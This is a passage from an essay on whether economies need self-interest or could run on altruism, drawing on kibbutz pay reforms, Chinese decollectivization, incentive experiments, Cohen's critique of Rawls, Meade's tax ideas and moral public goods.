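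At the best mix, an extra hour of work by one member leaves the others' income unchanged. It raises what they get from the part that everyone shares, and lowers what they get from the part divided according to work by the same amount. Concern for the others therefore gives the member no reason to work more or less.

Sympathy between members reduces the harm when the cooperative gets the mix wrong. Under equal pay, selfish members lose about 40 percent of the welfare they could have had, while members with an altruism weight of one half lose about 6 percent. Welfare does not fall in any of the three columns as θ rises towards 1.

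All this assumes that the cooperative can see how hard each member works.

### Who left the kibbutz, and who stayed

For most of the twentieth century, Israeli communes called kibbutzim gave members equal incomes whatever work they did. The founders hoped to shape people to care more about the group than about themselves, which was partly why they raised children communally.

In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members reported longer working weeks than Jewish Israelis in the cities or in other rural areas. An average kibbutz has about 440 members, so the formula for the pool implies that if they were selfish and nobody watched them, they would do only about 1/440 of the best amount of work.

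It is hard to tell how much of this effort came from altruism, because kibbutzim also made idleness uncomfortable, which gave members a personal stake in working. Members worked, ate and lived side by side, and gossip spread quickly. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, recalled a man who had been slacking. Nobody reproached him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was enough to make him leave the next morning.

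The economist Ran Abramitzky used the censuses of 1983 and 1995 to trace who left and who joined kibbutzim. Of 1,577 members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 had left by 1995. Educated and skilled members were the most likely to leave, and this pattern was stronger than among people who moved to the city from other rural places. Only 90 of the 16,789 outsiders in the sample joined, and they had earned about 20 percent less than those who stayed outside, even though kibbutzim screened applicants. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky also finds that a kibbutz's wealth helped keep members and preserve equal incomes. Members who left could not take a share of the common property.

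A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* advises care in generalising from these twelve years to the kibbutzim's much longer history. The years were also unusual, because many kibbutzim fell into debt and a high-tech boom raised the pay that skilled members could earn elsewhere.

The departures are weak evidence about a whole society of altruists. Abramitzky found that a sharing community has difficulty keeping its most productive members when the economy around it shares less. An engineer can leave a kibbutz for better pay in Tel Aviv only because Tel Aviv doesn't share its income equally, and if everyone had the same concern for others, no other place would offer better pay.

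The pay reforms are better evidence about work. Starting in the late 1990s, most kibbutzim let members keep some or most of their earnings, and by 2004 only about 15 percent still shared incomes fully. Kibbutzim in the more strongly socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing, as one would expect if concern for the group helps sustain income sharing.

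*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) compared kibbutzim that liberalized their labour markets early with similar ones that did so later, using about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011. After the reforms, members reported a better work ethic and a higher standard of living. They became more supportive of unequal wages and extra pay for overtime, but also of guaranteed support for weaker members. Their belief in the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" did not change.

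Abramitzky and Lavy (2014) found that students also responded, investing more in their high school education and later in further study if their kibbutzim reformed earlier. When all income goes into a common pool, a student does all the work of studying but keeps little of the extra income it brings.

These findings fit the model if members had an altruism weight somewhere between 0 and 1. They cared enough about the group to keep the kibbutz going for decades, but not enough to make pay irrelevant. Yet equal pay may have had benefits that the model leaves out. In a 2005 survey, members of fully equal kibbutzim rated their neighbours' work ethic lower, but their social atmosphere and cultural life higher, than members of similarly wealthy reformed kibbutzim did. Friendly company is part of a good life, so a gain in output after reform need not bring an equal gain in members' own welfare.

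### China's return to household farming

Until the late 1970s, Chinese farmers worked in production teams of about 20 to 30 neighbouring households. Each team first distributed income for basic needs and then divided the rest by work points, much as in Sen's cooperative. In *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, Lin (1989) points out that work points would have given people too much reason to work if team leaders had been able to measure effort perfectly. But they couldn't, because farm work stretches over many months and acres, its quality often shows only at harvest, and the weather affects the harvest too. Someone who worked harder therefore earned few extra points and gained little beyond a small share of the team's larger crop.

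In late 1978, some teams in Anhui province began contracting land and output quotas to individual households, at first secretly. The households could keep what they produced beyond their obligations. About 1 percent of teams had changed over by the end of 1979, and about 98 percent by the end of 1983. From 1980 to 1983, agricultural output rose by 26 percent.

Lin also reports that farmers used about 155 days of labour per acre of wheat in 1980 and about 100 in 1983. Labour on rice and corn fell by similar proportions. Tractors can't explain this, because the area that farmers ploughed by tractor shrank over the same years. Lin concludes that people put much more effort into each day. Work points had given them a reason to turn up, but they had more reason to get the work done once the crop was theirs.

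How much the end of collective farming raised output is disputed, because other things changed at the same time. In 1979 the state raised the price it paid for crops beyond the quota by about 40 percent, and farmers were using far more fertiliser. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Lin compared provinces that left collective farming at different speeds and attributed about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984 to the change.

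Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, describe a serious challenge to this estimate. Lin compared each year's crops with the number of teams that had changed over by the end of that year, so some of the growth may have come before the reform. When the economist Xu used the previous year's figure instead, in 2012, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Sun and Chen reply that provinces did not change over at random. For example, the government at first allowed the experiment only in poor and remote areas, which could hide its benefits. They use earlier bad weather, which pushed villages towards household farming, to isolate the part of the change unrelated to a province's prospects. With this method they find a larger effect than ordinary comparisons do.

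The method works only if past bad weather affected later harvests in no other way. That may not hold, since a drought can leave farmers with fewer animals or less seed, and yields also tend to recover after a bad year. Even so, the fall in labour per acre is hard to explain without a change in effort, however much of the growth came from that change.

Economists and historians also disagree about why the system changed. Lin emphasises that farmers developed household farming themselves and that it spread because of its merits. Meng (2025), in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change*, rejects explanations based on economic efficiency alone, and those that see the change as purely a movement from below or an order from above. Household farming could have raised effort whatever led people to adopt it.

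The reform changed how farmers earned their income but presumably left their concern for one another much as it was. It is good evidence that people with ordinary motives work harder for themselves than for a pool of 20 or 30 households, but it doesn't show how a team of impartial farmers would have done, because nobody observed one.

### Pressing keys for the Red Cross

A more direct test compares how hard people work for someone else's benefit with how hard they work for their own. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone received a dollar to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The experimenters randomly assigned people to 18 groups of about 550, which differed in what depended on the score. The results for six of the groups were as follows:

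| Extra reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points, to the participant | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, to the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, to the participant | 2,029 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, to the participant | 2,175 |

People with no stake in their score still did 70 percent as much as the best-paid group. They may have felt they owed some effort for the dollar, enjoyed the challenge, or feared that the experimenters would reject poor work.

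At a cent per 100 points, working for the Red Cross raised the score by about three-quarters as much as working for oneself. But a cent for the Red Cross had about the same effect as a tenth of a cent for oneself, which suggests an altruism weight nearer to one tenth than three-quarters. Small differences in score can reflect large differences in motivation here, because people were pressing the keys nearly as fast as they could. Even a tenfold rise in their own pay increased the score by only 7 percent.

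Even this number changes with the size of the donation. When the Red Cross received ten times as much, people worked no harder, so by the same reasoning the weight they gave the charity fell to about one hundredth. DellaVigna and Pope explain this by "warm glow", the satisfaction of having helped, which doesn't depend on how much good the help does. The 208 academic experts who forecast the results had expected, on average, that people would work harder for the larger donation.

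If people's concern for others generally works like this, the altruism weight doesn't describe it well. Someone with a constant θ works harder when the work does more good, while someone who wants only to have helped puts in about as much effort whether the work is useful or nearly useless. A society that relied on people of the second kind would have trouble getting its most valuable work done. Pay would fix that too. But how people press keys for ten minutes, for a bonus of perhaps 20 cents to a distant charity, is weak evidence of how nurses or farmers work over a lifetime.

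The experiment also offers evidence on whether money drives out better motives. A payment of only a cent per 1,000 points might feel insulting, and about 35 percent of the experts expected people who received it to do worse than people who earned nothing extra. The people who received it did 24 percent better, almost exactly what one would predict from the other payments if the small sum drove out no other motive. But people had little reason to do this task for its own sake, so there may have been no better motive to drive out.

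### Why would people who believe in equality ask for more pay?

If incentives are needed because people are self-interested, the people who need them may be open to criticism. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this objection against John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare, not by total welfare. Rawls's difference principle permits unequal incomes only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. Higher pay for some can meet this condition when it leads them to do work that also benefits others.

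Suppose half the people in a large society have scarce talents. If everyone earns the same, the talented people don't work hard, and everyone has an income of 10. If the talented people can have 20, they work harder, and there is enough for everyone else to have 12. Rawls would permit this inequality if no other arrangement gave the others more than 12.

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) and *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen asked why the others can't have more. When the talented people work hard, the average income is 16, so everyone could have 16 if the talented worked just as hard for the same pay as everybody else. Only their unwillingness prevents this. Their refusal would be unsurprising if they were selfish, but people in Rawls's just society accept the difference principle, and Cohen doubts that anyone who accepts it can insist on extra pay for doing what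 would help the worst off.

Cohen compares them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the parents could offer this argument as advice, but it is shameful coming from the kidnapper because he makes the second premise true.

Povey notices a similar tension in economics, where theorists imagine moral people who design their society for the general good and then pursue only their own advantage within it. The economist James Meade, whom Povey quotes, described ideal citizens as "acting selfishly in the market place and altruistically at the ballot box". Cohen challenges this view by asking why people who vote for equality should stop caring about it when they negotiate a salary.

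Defenders of Rawls answer that principles of justice apply to a society's basic institutions, such as its laws and economic system, and that people may pursue their own aims within fair institutions. Cohen replies that customs and family habits shape people's prospects as deeply as many laws do, so he doubts that justice should apply to tax law but not to the attitudes with which people choose jobs and bargain over pay.

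Andrew Williams raised a more practical difficulty in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He argued that rules of justice should be public, so that people can tell whether others are keeping them. Cohen allows extra pay for unusually burdensome work because the pay makes people's lives more equal overall. But other people can't see how burdensome a surgeon finds surgery, so they can't tell whether the surgeon is asking for fair compensation or for more than that. The leaders of Chinese production teams had a similar problem.

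Critics also worry that talented people would lose the freedom to choose their work. One of Cohen's examples is a woman who could be a doctor but would rather be a gardener unless medicine paid far more. If she cared equally about everyone's welfare, she could still choose gardening in some cases. If her patients would gain 10 units of welfare from her choosing medicine and she would lose 3, she would become a doctor without a bonus. If she would lose 12, she would garden, because that would make total welfare higher.

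Cohen accepts that morality lets people give their own interests somewhat more weight than those of others, which here means an altruism weight below 1. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* (1998), David Estlund argued that this concession is hard to limit. If surgeons may hold out for more money for themselves, they may also do so for their children or for a cause they believe in, and much of the inequality that Cohen objected to could return.

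None of this makes the surgeon's self-interest useful. Cohen and Estlund are discussing how much people can be morally required to do, and people may be entitled to favour themselves even when doing so lowers total welfare. Rawls only needs to claim that higher pay can be a remedy. Many kibbutz members seem to have ended up close to his position, since they still believed in equality but came to support unequal wages.

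### Earning money as a duty

In *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981), the political theorist Joseph Carens proposed a way to keep unequal wages without unequal incomes after tax. In his proposal, firms compete, wages differ, and people look for well-paid work, as in any market economy, but the state taxes and redistributes income so that everyone has the same amount to spend. People still seek high earnings because they consider it their duty to contribute and take satisfaction in doing so. Carens keeps unequal pre-tax wages because they indicate where work is most wanted.

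In the pool of ten people, someone with this sense of duty works as if they could keep everything they produce. They choose an effort of 1, although they receive only a tenth of the output, and everyone reaches a welfare of 0.5, the same result as under private reward or equal concern. Carens's citizens don't need any particular affection for the other nine, so his proposal depends less on people's feelings than universal altruism does.

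Carens's proposal still relies heavily on people's sense of duty. Kibbutzim used something similar when they gave prestigious posts, without extra pay, to the members who contributed most. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, appeals to do one's best and comparisons with other people raised scores by 15 to 21 percent, slightly less than paying a cent per 1,000 points did. But Carens needs such motives to be as strong as the desire for money and to last for a working life. If they are only half as strong, effort in the pool of ten is 0.55 and welfare is about 0.4, the same as with an altruism weight of one half.

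Earnings are also an imperfect measure of contribution. A firm with no competitors can earn more by producing less and charging more, and someone who looks after a sick parent at home earns nothing. A person who took the duty to earn as much as possible literally would raise the firm's prices, or stop caring for the parent to do paid work. They would also work too much, because they would keep working even when an extra hour benefits others by 10 but harms them by 12, which lowers total welfare.

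Carens avoids overwork by letting people balance earnings against leisure and pleasant work, as they do when they can keep the money. But then nobody else can tell whether a colleague took an easier job because they really disliked the harder one or because their sense of duty had faded. In an ordinary market, people who slack off bear much of the loss themselves. Under Carens's tax, they would have as much to spend as before, and everyone else would bear the loss.

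## Can taxes and transfers combine self-interested work with concern for others?

Carens relied on a sense of duty to make people earn as if they were working for themselves, then share the income for everyone's benefit. Meade wrote in 1973 that ideal citizens would instead develop "a real split personality", with different motives at work and when voting. They would take the best-paid work they could find, then vote for taxes that move income to people who need it more. Cohen thought such people were inconsistent, but their society might still work well.

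James Meade spent most of his career trying to reconcile an efficient economy with a fair distribution of income. Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, describe his imagined country of Agathotopia, a "Good Place" for imperfect people who pursue their own economic interests. Everyone receives a Citizen's Income, a tax-free monthly payment that in its pure form replaces all other benefits. The state pays for it partly by taxing income from the first pound. Atkinson and Weale leave open whether voters would accept the tax rate that an adequate payment requires.

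### What a market does with selfish people

Meade's reason for wanting selfishness in the market comes from two theorems of welfare economics. Both concern outcomes that are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off unless somebody else becomes worse off. According to the first theorem, trade among selfish people leads to such an outcome under these conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
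- There is a market for everything people care about, so nobody helps or harms others except through prices.
- Everyone knows what they are buying and selling.

Each person trades until another pound spent on bread would do them as much good as another pound spent on beer. Since everyone faces the same prices, no further swap of bread for beer could then benefit both sides.

Conversely, under the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the state first transfers the right amount of purchasing power between people and then lets them trade. This requires further assumptions about tastes and technology, for example that firms' average costs don't keep falling as they grow. The transfers must also be lump sums, meaning that what a person pays or receives doesn't depend on anything they do.

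An efficient division of income can still leave total welfare very low. Suppose one person has an income of 100, another has 1, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their income. An extra unit of income is then worth 100 times as much to the poorer person. Total welfare is 4.6, but it would be 7.8 if they split the income equally. Both divisions are efficient because neither person can gain without the other losing.

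Meade met a real case of this when he wrote a report on Mauritius. The island had so many workers for so few jobs that it would have been efficient for employers to treat labour as free. But a wage of zero would have given nearly all the national income to a few "sugar barons".

The two theorems together seem to justify Meade's division of motives. Self-interest would run the market, and altruistic voters would choose the lump sums.

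### The state cannot see who could earn more

Lump-sum taxes and transfers would work if the state knew how able everyone was, as Joseph Stiglitz explains in *New Perspectives on Public Finance* (2002). Since the state can't observe ability, it has to tax income and spending, which people can change in response. The economist James Mirrlees built his theory of taxation on this problem.

Blundell and Preston (2019), in *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond*, trace the conflict between equal incomes and incentives to work back to Edgeworth. Maximising total welfare gives a strong reason to equalise incomes, because the rich benefit least from their last pound. Edgeworth wrote in 1897 that "the acme of socialism is thus for a moment sighted", but he immediately raised doubts about the effect on production. A state that knew everyone's ability could make the most productive people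 work harder without letting them spend more than anyone else, but real states can observe only what people earn. A gifted surgeon can pass for someone less gifted by working less, so the state has to reward able people enough that they choose not to.

A socialist state would face the same difficulty. Mirrlees, in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, points out that even if the state employed everybody, highly skilled work should be worth considerably more than those workers take home, so the state would in effect be taxing them too.

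A small example shows how much selfish work costs. An earner produces e units at a burden of e²/2, as in the pool of ten people. The state takes a fraction t of the output and gives it to someone who can't work, to whom each unit is worth 2. The earner's own welfare is (1 − t)e − e²/2, and the recipient's is 2te. An earner with an altruism weight of θ values an extra unit of output at 1 − t for the part they keep and 2θt for the part the recipient gets. They work until the burden of the next unit matches that value, so

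e = 1 − t + 2θt.

Total welfare is (1 + t)e − e²/2. For each altruism weight, the table shows the tax rate that maximizes it.

| Altruism weight θ | Best tax rate | Effort | Earner's own welfare | Recipient's own welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

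Without a tax, a selfish earner chooses an effort of 1 and keeps everything, which gives a total of 0.5. The best tax raises the total to 0.67, closing only about a ninth of the gap between untaxed selfish people and impartial ones. If Meade's citizens are completely selfish at work, they can't do better than 0.67 here either, however altruistically they vote.

An earner who gives the recipient's welfare a weight of one quarter would give nothing voluntarily, because they would lose 1 by giving and value the recipient's gain at only 0.5. Their concern for the recipient would therefore have no effect without a tax. With a tax, that concern makes them less inclined to cut back their work, so the state can tax them more heavily and total welfare reaches 0.90. At a weight of one half, the earner minds losing a unit exactly as much as they value the recipient's getting it, and works as if there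 were no tax. An impartial earner would voluntarily give away everything they produced, so the tax changes nothing for them.

The figures in the last row are extreme because each unit is worth 2 to the recipient, however many they already have. If each extra unit benefited the recipient less than the one before, an impartial earner would stop well before becoming this badly off. In the example, the total keeps rising as concern for others increases, up to equal concern, so taxes reduce the harm from selfishness but don't make it beneficial.

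A lump-sum tax would do much better if the state could tell that the earner was able to work. It could then tax them 2, whatever they earned. Even a selfish earner would have to produce 2 to pay it, and total welfare would be 2, the same as among impartial people. But the earner would be so much worse off than the person who can't work that anyone able to work would try to hide that ability.

### How high should the tax be?

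The paper *Tax Salience* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best flat tax on selfish people:

t / (1 − t) = (1 − h) / ε.

Here ε is the percentage by which earnings fall when the share that people keep falls by one percent. The term h is roughly the value of an extra unit to the people who pay the tax, divided by its value to those who receive the revenue. In the example, h is one half and ε is 1, which gives the rate of one third found above. If ε were one quarter instead, the best rate would be two thirds. Two people who agree about the value of helping the poor can therefore disagree widely about tax rates if they disagree about how strongly earnings respond to them.

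*Tax Salience* is mainly about people who overlook part of the tax they pay, which makes them work harder and raises total welfare. In the example, a selfish earner who didn't notice the tax at all would behave exactly like an earner with an altruism weight of one half. A government could in principle rely on people's confusion about taxes instead of their concern for others. If taxes had to be transparent, people would work less for the same degree of equality.

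Mirrlees had expected a careful analysis to support high tax rates, but his first calculations, published in 1971, produced fairly low rates that varied little with income. Blundell and Preston stress that he didn't regard this result as final. Other economists tried different assumptions about people's preferences and about how ability varies, and by 1996 Mirrlees thought that rates should be higher than he had first calculated. He also called a well-known theorem that the very highest earner should pay no tax on their last pound "practically irrelevant". The theory shows that workers' self-interest limits how much a government can redistribute, but it doesn't establish that the limit is low.

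### How concern for others narrows a bargain

The first welfare theorem assumes that people affect one another only through prices. This assumption fails when people care about each other, because one person's poverty then makes others worse off too.

Edgeworth saw that sympathy narrows the range of bargains two people might strike. When they divide two goods between them, the efficient divisions form a line called the contract curve. If both people are selfish, the line runs from one of them having everything to the other having everything. Povey works through a case in which each gives the other's welfare three quarters as much weight as their own and benefits less from each extra unit. If free to choose, either would keep 64 percent of both goods and give the other person 36 percent. Neither wants a larger share than that, so the curve no longer includes the most unequal divisions. If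 each cared about the other as much as about themselves, only an even split would remain.

The part of the curve that remains does not move. This result, known as the non-twisting theorem, holds as long as people respect each other's tastes, so it fails if I want you to have more vegetables than you would choose for yourself. When it holds, two people who care about each other should still trade bread for beer just as selfish people would, and their concern affects only how much each ends up with. This is the best theoretical support for Meade's idea that people can leave trade to self-interest and use politics to decide who gets how much.

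Two people would probably bargain their way out of a very unequal division that neither wants. Large groups may not, because one rich person can make a friend noticeably better off but can hardly change the average income of the poor. A market can therefore stay at a division that every rich person in it thinks is too unequal.

### Why people vote for a tax they would not pay alone

In 1969 the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers argued that redistribution can benefit those who pay for it as well as those who receive it, if the payers care about the recipients. When many rich people care about the same poor people, each is pleased when the others give. Relieving poverty is then a public good, and like other public goods it attracts too few voluntary contributions.

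Suppose that 1,000 rich people each have an income of 100, that 1,000 poor people each have 1, and that welfare is again the logarithm of income. One unit is worth 0.01 to a rich person and 1 to a poor person, so a rich person makes a gift alone only if their altruism weight exceeds 0.01. Now let them vote on a small tax that takes one unit from every rich person and gives one to every poor person. The voter still loses 0.01, but 1,000 poor people gain about 1 each, while the other 999 rich people lose 0.01 each. The voter is in favour if

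θ × (1,000 − 9.99) > 0.01,

which means a weight above about 0.00001. A rich person can care a thousand times too little to give and still want everyone to pay.

| Altruism weight θ of the rich | What each gives voluntarily | The tax each would vote for | Share of the possible welfare gain from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 7 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 33 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 47 | over 99% |
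| 0.5 | 33 | 49 | over 99% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100% |

People who value a stranger's welfare at a thousandth of their own would vote for a tax of 33, the same amount that people with a weight of one half would give without any tax. In general, when n rich people with a weight of θ vote, they choose the division that voluntary givers would reach with a weight of

nθ / (1 + (n − 1)θ).

Povey calls markets, legislatures and legal systems "altruism amplification devices". Here, voting amplifies an altruistic weight of 0.001 by a factor of about 500. Impartial people would share equally without a vote, so voting would not amplify their altruism.

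The tax that rich people vote for lowers their own welfare, but they prefer the outcome because their aims include the welfare of the poor. At a weight of 0.001, a rich person's own welfare falls from 4.6 to 4.2, while a poor person's rises from 0 to 3.5. The example assumes that the rich earn 100 whatever the tax. If they worked less when taxed, as in Mirrlees's theory, each of them would lose more for every unit that reached the poor, and would vote for a lower rate.

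Paul Christiano describes a similar case in his essay *Moral public goods*. A kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has the income of 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about themselves. Money does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so no noble gives anything. Christiano writes that the nobles would still prefer a 90 percent income tax, shared out equally, to no tax. On his assumptions, they would only just prefer it. Their preferred rate would be about 45 percent, because the nobles would then have as much in total as the peasants.

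The libertarian economist David Friedman argued that the poor don't need politicians, because someone will feed a hungry man if almost everyone wants him fed, and politicians won't feed him if almost nobody does. Christiano answers that compulsion matters because it lets each person pay only if everyone else does. One reader of his essay replied that some people are much more generous than others, so wherever most people support a tax, the most generous quarter could probably pay for the help themselves. But private giving has the same problem within that generous group. If a quarter of the rich people in the example above had a weight of 0.02 and the rest had none, the generous ones would stop giving once each poor person had about 1.9. The tax they wanted would have brought each poor person nearly 50.

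The remedy requires a state that can collect the tax and voters who control that state. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which later developed the idea, concludes that societies are most likely to pay for moral public goods when power is widely spread but the government can tax people to fund what they vote for.

If relieving poverty is a public good for the rich of all countries, we might expect governments to agree on it as they have agreed on protecting the ozone layer. Rich countries have a long-standing target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but one of Christiano's readers found no sign that aid had followed it, and suspected that many people value being seen to help more than ending poverty. Christiano thinks that countries rarely coordinate well on anything, so the failure is weak evidence about what people want.

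Christiano also doubts that a fixed altruism weight describes most people. Someone who values themselves more than ten million times as much as a stranger has no reason to donate to almost anything. But because there are billions of strangers, someone with any greater concern for each would value everyone else together more than a hundred times as much as themselves, and would give up their whole future to make everybody else's life slightly better. Most people give a little but would refuse to make that sacrifice. Christiano thinks they treat charity more like chipping in for a local park, where people do their share without calculating what it achieves.

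The arithmetic also bears on an old accusation against rich people who call for equality but keep their money. Jeffrey Paul's *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism* reports a defence that Cohen considered, that someone who values equality for its own sake can't bring it about even by giving away everything. This defence doesn't work for people who want equality because it would make poor people's lives better, since every gift does some of that. But if they care about strangers a thousandth as much as about themselves, they can consistently vote for a large tax and give nothing, though they are far from impartial.

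### Do people vote against their own interests?

Meade's division requires people to be more generous as voters than as workers and customers. Public choice economists, who explain politics with the assumptions they use for markets, doubted that people change so much when they vote. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock founded much of this approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In their chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, they assume that the same basic values guide a person in politics and in the market, though they grant that narrow pleasures seem to count for more in the market. Later in the book, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 3170* (2020) reprints, they warn that moving an activity out of the market "cannot itself change the nature of man".

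Brennan and Hamlin, in *Democratic Devices and Desires*, argue that people can behave differently without changing their nature. Everyone has both selfish and moral motives, and the moral ones carry more weight in politics because people have to justify their positions to others. It may also matter that a single vote rarely decides the result. If a tax would cost me £5,000 and my vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive, voting for the tax costs me half a penny on average. This doesn't affect the choice of someone who puts a fixed weight on other people's welfare, because the good they can expect their vote to do shrinks in the same proportion. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to have done the right thing, since they get that satisfaction whether or not their vote is decisive, at almost no expected cost. The same is true of someone who votes out of spite.

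Swiss citizens vote directly on proposals to redistribute income, so Switzerland offers some of the best evidence. In *Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (2020), Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and Julien Senn measured how a broad sample of Swiss people shared money with others and whether they supported such proposals. Only a minority were primarily selfish. People who cared more about others were more likely to support redistribution, and this link was stronger among people with above-average incomes, who had the most to lose. But when a proposal aimed to reduce the incomes of the rich, dislike of inequality predicted support, while altruistic concern for total welfare and the worst off did not. This suggests that some people who voted against their own interests were pursuing something other than total welfare.

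People can also vote against their own interest for reasons unrelated to concern for others. *Information of income position and its impact on perceived tax burden* (2021) describes an internet experiment in Japan in which people learned how their income ranked. Standard theory predicts that people who learn they are richer than they thought will want less redistribution, and that those who learn they are poorer will want more. On the whole, the news changed neither group's views. One explanation is that people who distrust the state may not support redistribution even when they would gain from it. Only about 24 percent of Japanese people have confidence in their government, compared with 59 percent of Swedes.

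Voters look much more selfish in another experiment. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, Polish participants played in pairs with unequal incomes, such as 60 złoty and 15, and voted on a tax that would move money between them. The poorer players voted for high taxes, especially when the gap was wide, even though part of the transfer would be lost, about 95 percent of it in the most wasteful cases. These votes often differed from what the players had described as fair. A vote in a group of two has a large effect on the voter's own income, so the result is compatible with the idea that people are generous in elections partly because a single vote there has little effect on what they earn or pay.

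If that idea is right, Meade's citizens don't need split personalities. The same moderately selfish person would bargain hard over a salary, where generosity is expensive, and vote to help the poor, since voting generously costs almost nothing. Whether their votes help the poor depends on how well they understand the effects of taxes and benefits.

### Does selfishness at work spread?

Meade's division could still fail over time if people who spend their working lives pursuing money come to care less about anything else. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where people gave blood without payment, with the United States, where many sold it. Titmuss argued that a market in blood discourages people from giving, and that it yields worse blood because sellers have a reason to hide illnesses.

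Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the first claim in Sweden in 2008. They invited people to take a health examination to become blood donors, and offered some of them about $7. The payment reduced the share of women who agreed from 52 percent to 30 percent, and had no clear effect on men. When women could give the money to a charity, the share returned to its earlier level. However, when Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field evidence on actual blood donations in 2013, they found that 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donations. Many of these rewards were gifts or vouchers, which may feel less like a wage than cash does.

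Samuel Bowles, an economist, generalised the worry in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He argues that a reward or a fine can change people's existing moral motives, so its effect doesn't simply add to theirs, as policymakers usually assume. In one of his examples, day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt an obligation to the staff apparently came to see extra time as something they could buy. People may also infer from an offer of payment that the task is unpleasant, as Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole show in work that Povey cites.

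In the earlier examples, Bowles's claim means that θ depends on the policy. A policy that weakened altruism would harm work more than voting. If a system of wages and taxes reduced the earner's altruism weight from one quarter to zero, the highest total welfare that any tax could achieve would drop from 0.90 to 0.67. If the rich voters' concern for strangers fell by nine-tenths, from 0.01 to 0.001, they would still choose a tax of 33, down from 47. Support for redistribution would collapse only if that concern almost disappeared.

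Peter Turchin, who studies how large societies evolve, argues in a reply to the economist Branko Milanovic that people who get used to pursuing their own interests at work become more selfish elsewhere. He adds that those who grow rich can buy the officials and laws they want. He points out that economics students contribute less than other students in public goods experiments. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so this is poor evidence that the teaching changed them. Turchin's other example is Russia in the 1990s, where output fell by more than half, though he admits that the causes were complex.

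Turchin has a better argument from logic. If everyone will do anything for money, criminals pay the police to look away and judges sell their verdicts, however well designed the rules are. Povey similarly concludes that an honest state is a public good that a society can't provide through compulsion alone, because somebody would have to compel the people doing the enforcing. So a market of selfish people needs some people who are not selfish to keep it running. Turchin doesn't object to ordinary bargaining, and says he would haggle as hard as he could over a rug in a market in Fez. He would have little objection to Meade's citizens if they competed on price but didn't cheat or bribe.

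Recent evidence suggests that single payments do little harm to people's other motives. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in Sweden offered randomly chosen people money to take a first dose of vaccine. Florian Schneider and colleagues reported in 2023 that the offer didn't harm people's later willingness to be vaccinated, their moral behaviour or their trust in others, and they could rule out even small harmful effects. This agrees with DellaVigna and Pope's finding that a tiny payment for pressing keys didn't reduce effort.

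A payment for one injection is a much smaller influence than decades of paid work. The kibbutz pay reforms come closer to testing Meade's idea, and members still supported helping the weak after the reforms. But many kibbutz members had chosen a life of sharing, and people who grow up in an ordinary market economy may be less concerned for strangers when they vote.

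## How would altruists know what other people want?

People who vote or work for the good of others can still do harm if they are wrong about what those people want. Most people know their own wants better than anyone else does, and they reveal them when they buy, sell and vote in their own interest. Some economists therefore value self-interest as a source of information.

Sidgwick argued that people can usually help themselves more effectively than they can help strangers, because they know themselves better. This gives an impartial person a reason to spend time on themselves, but not to care less about others. The information argument supports partial self-interest only if altruists would know less about each other than self-interested people do, or would make worse use of what they know.

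### What people learn from prices

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his "benevolence". He also argued that people can judge where to invest their own money much better than any statesman can, because they know their own situation. He doubted that merchants who "affected to trade for the public good" did much good.

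Friedrich Hayek developed the point about knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Each knows how easily they could switch to another metal, which no central planner could find out for all of them. The price combines this scattered knowledge into one number that everyone can act on.

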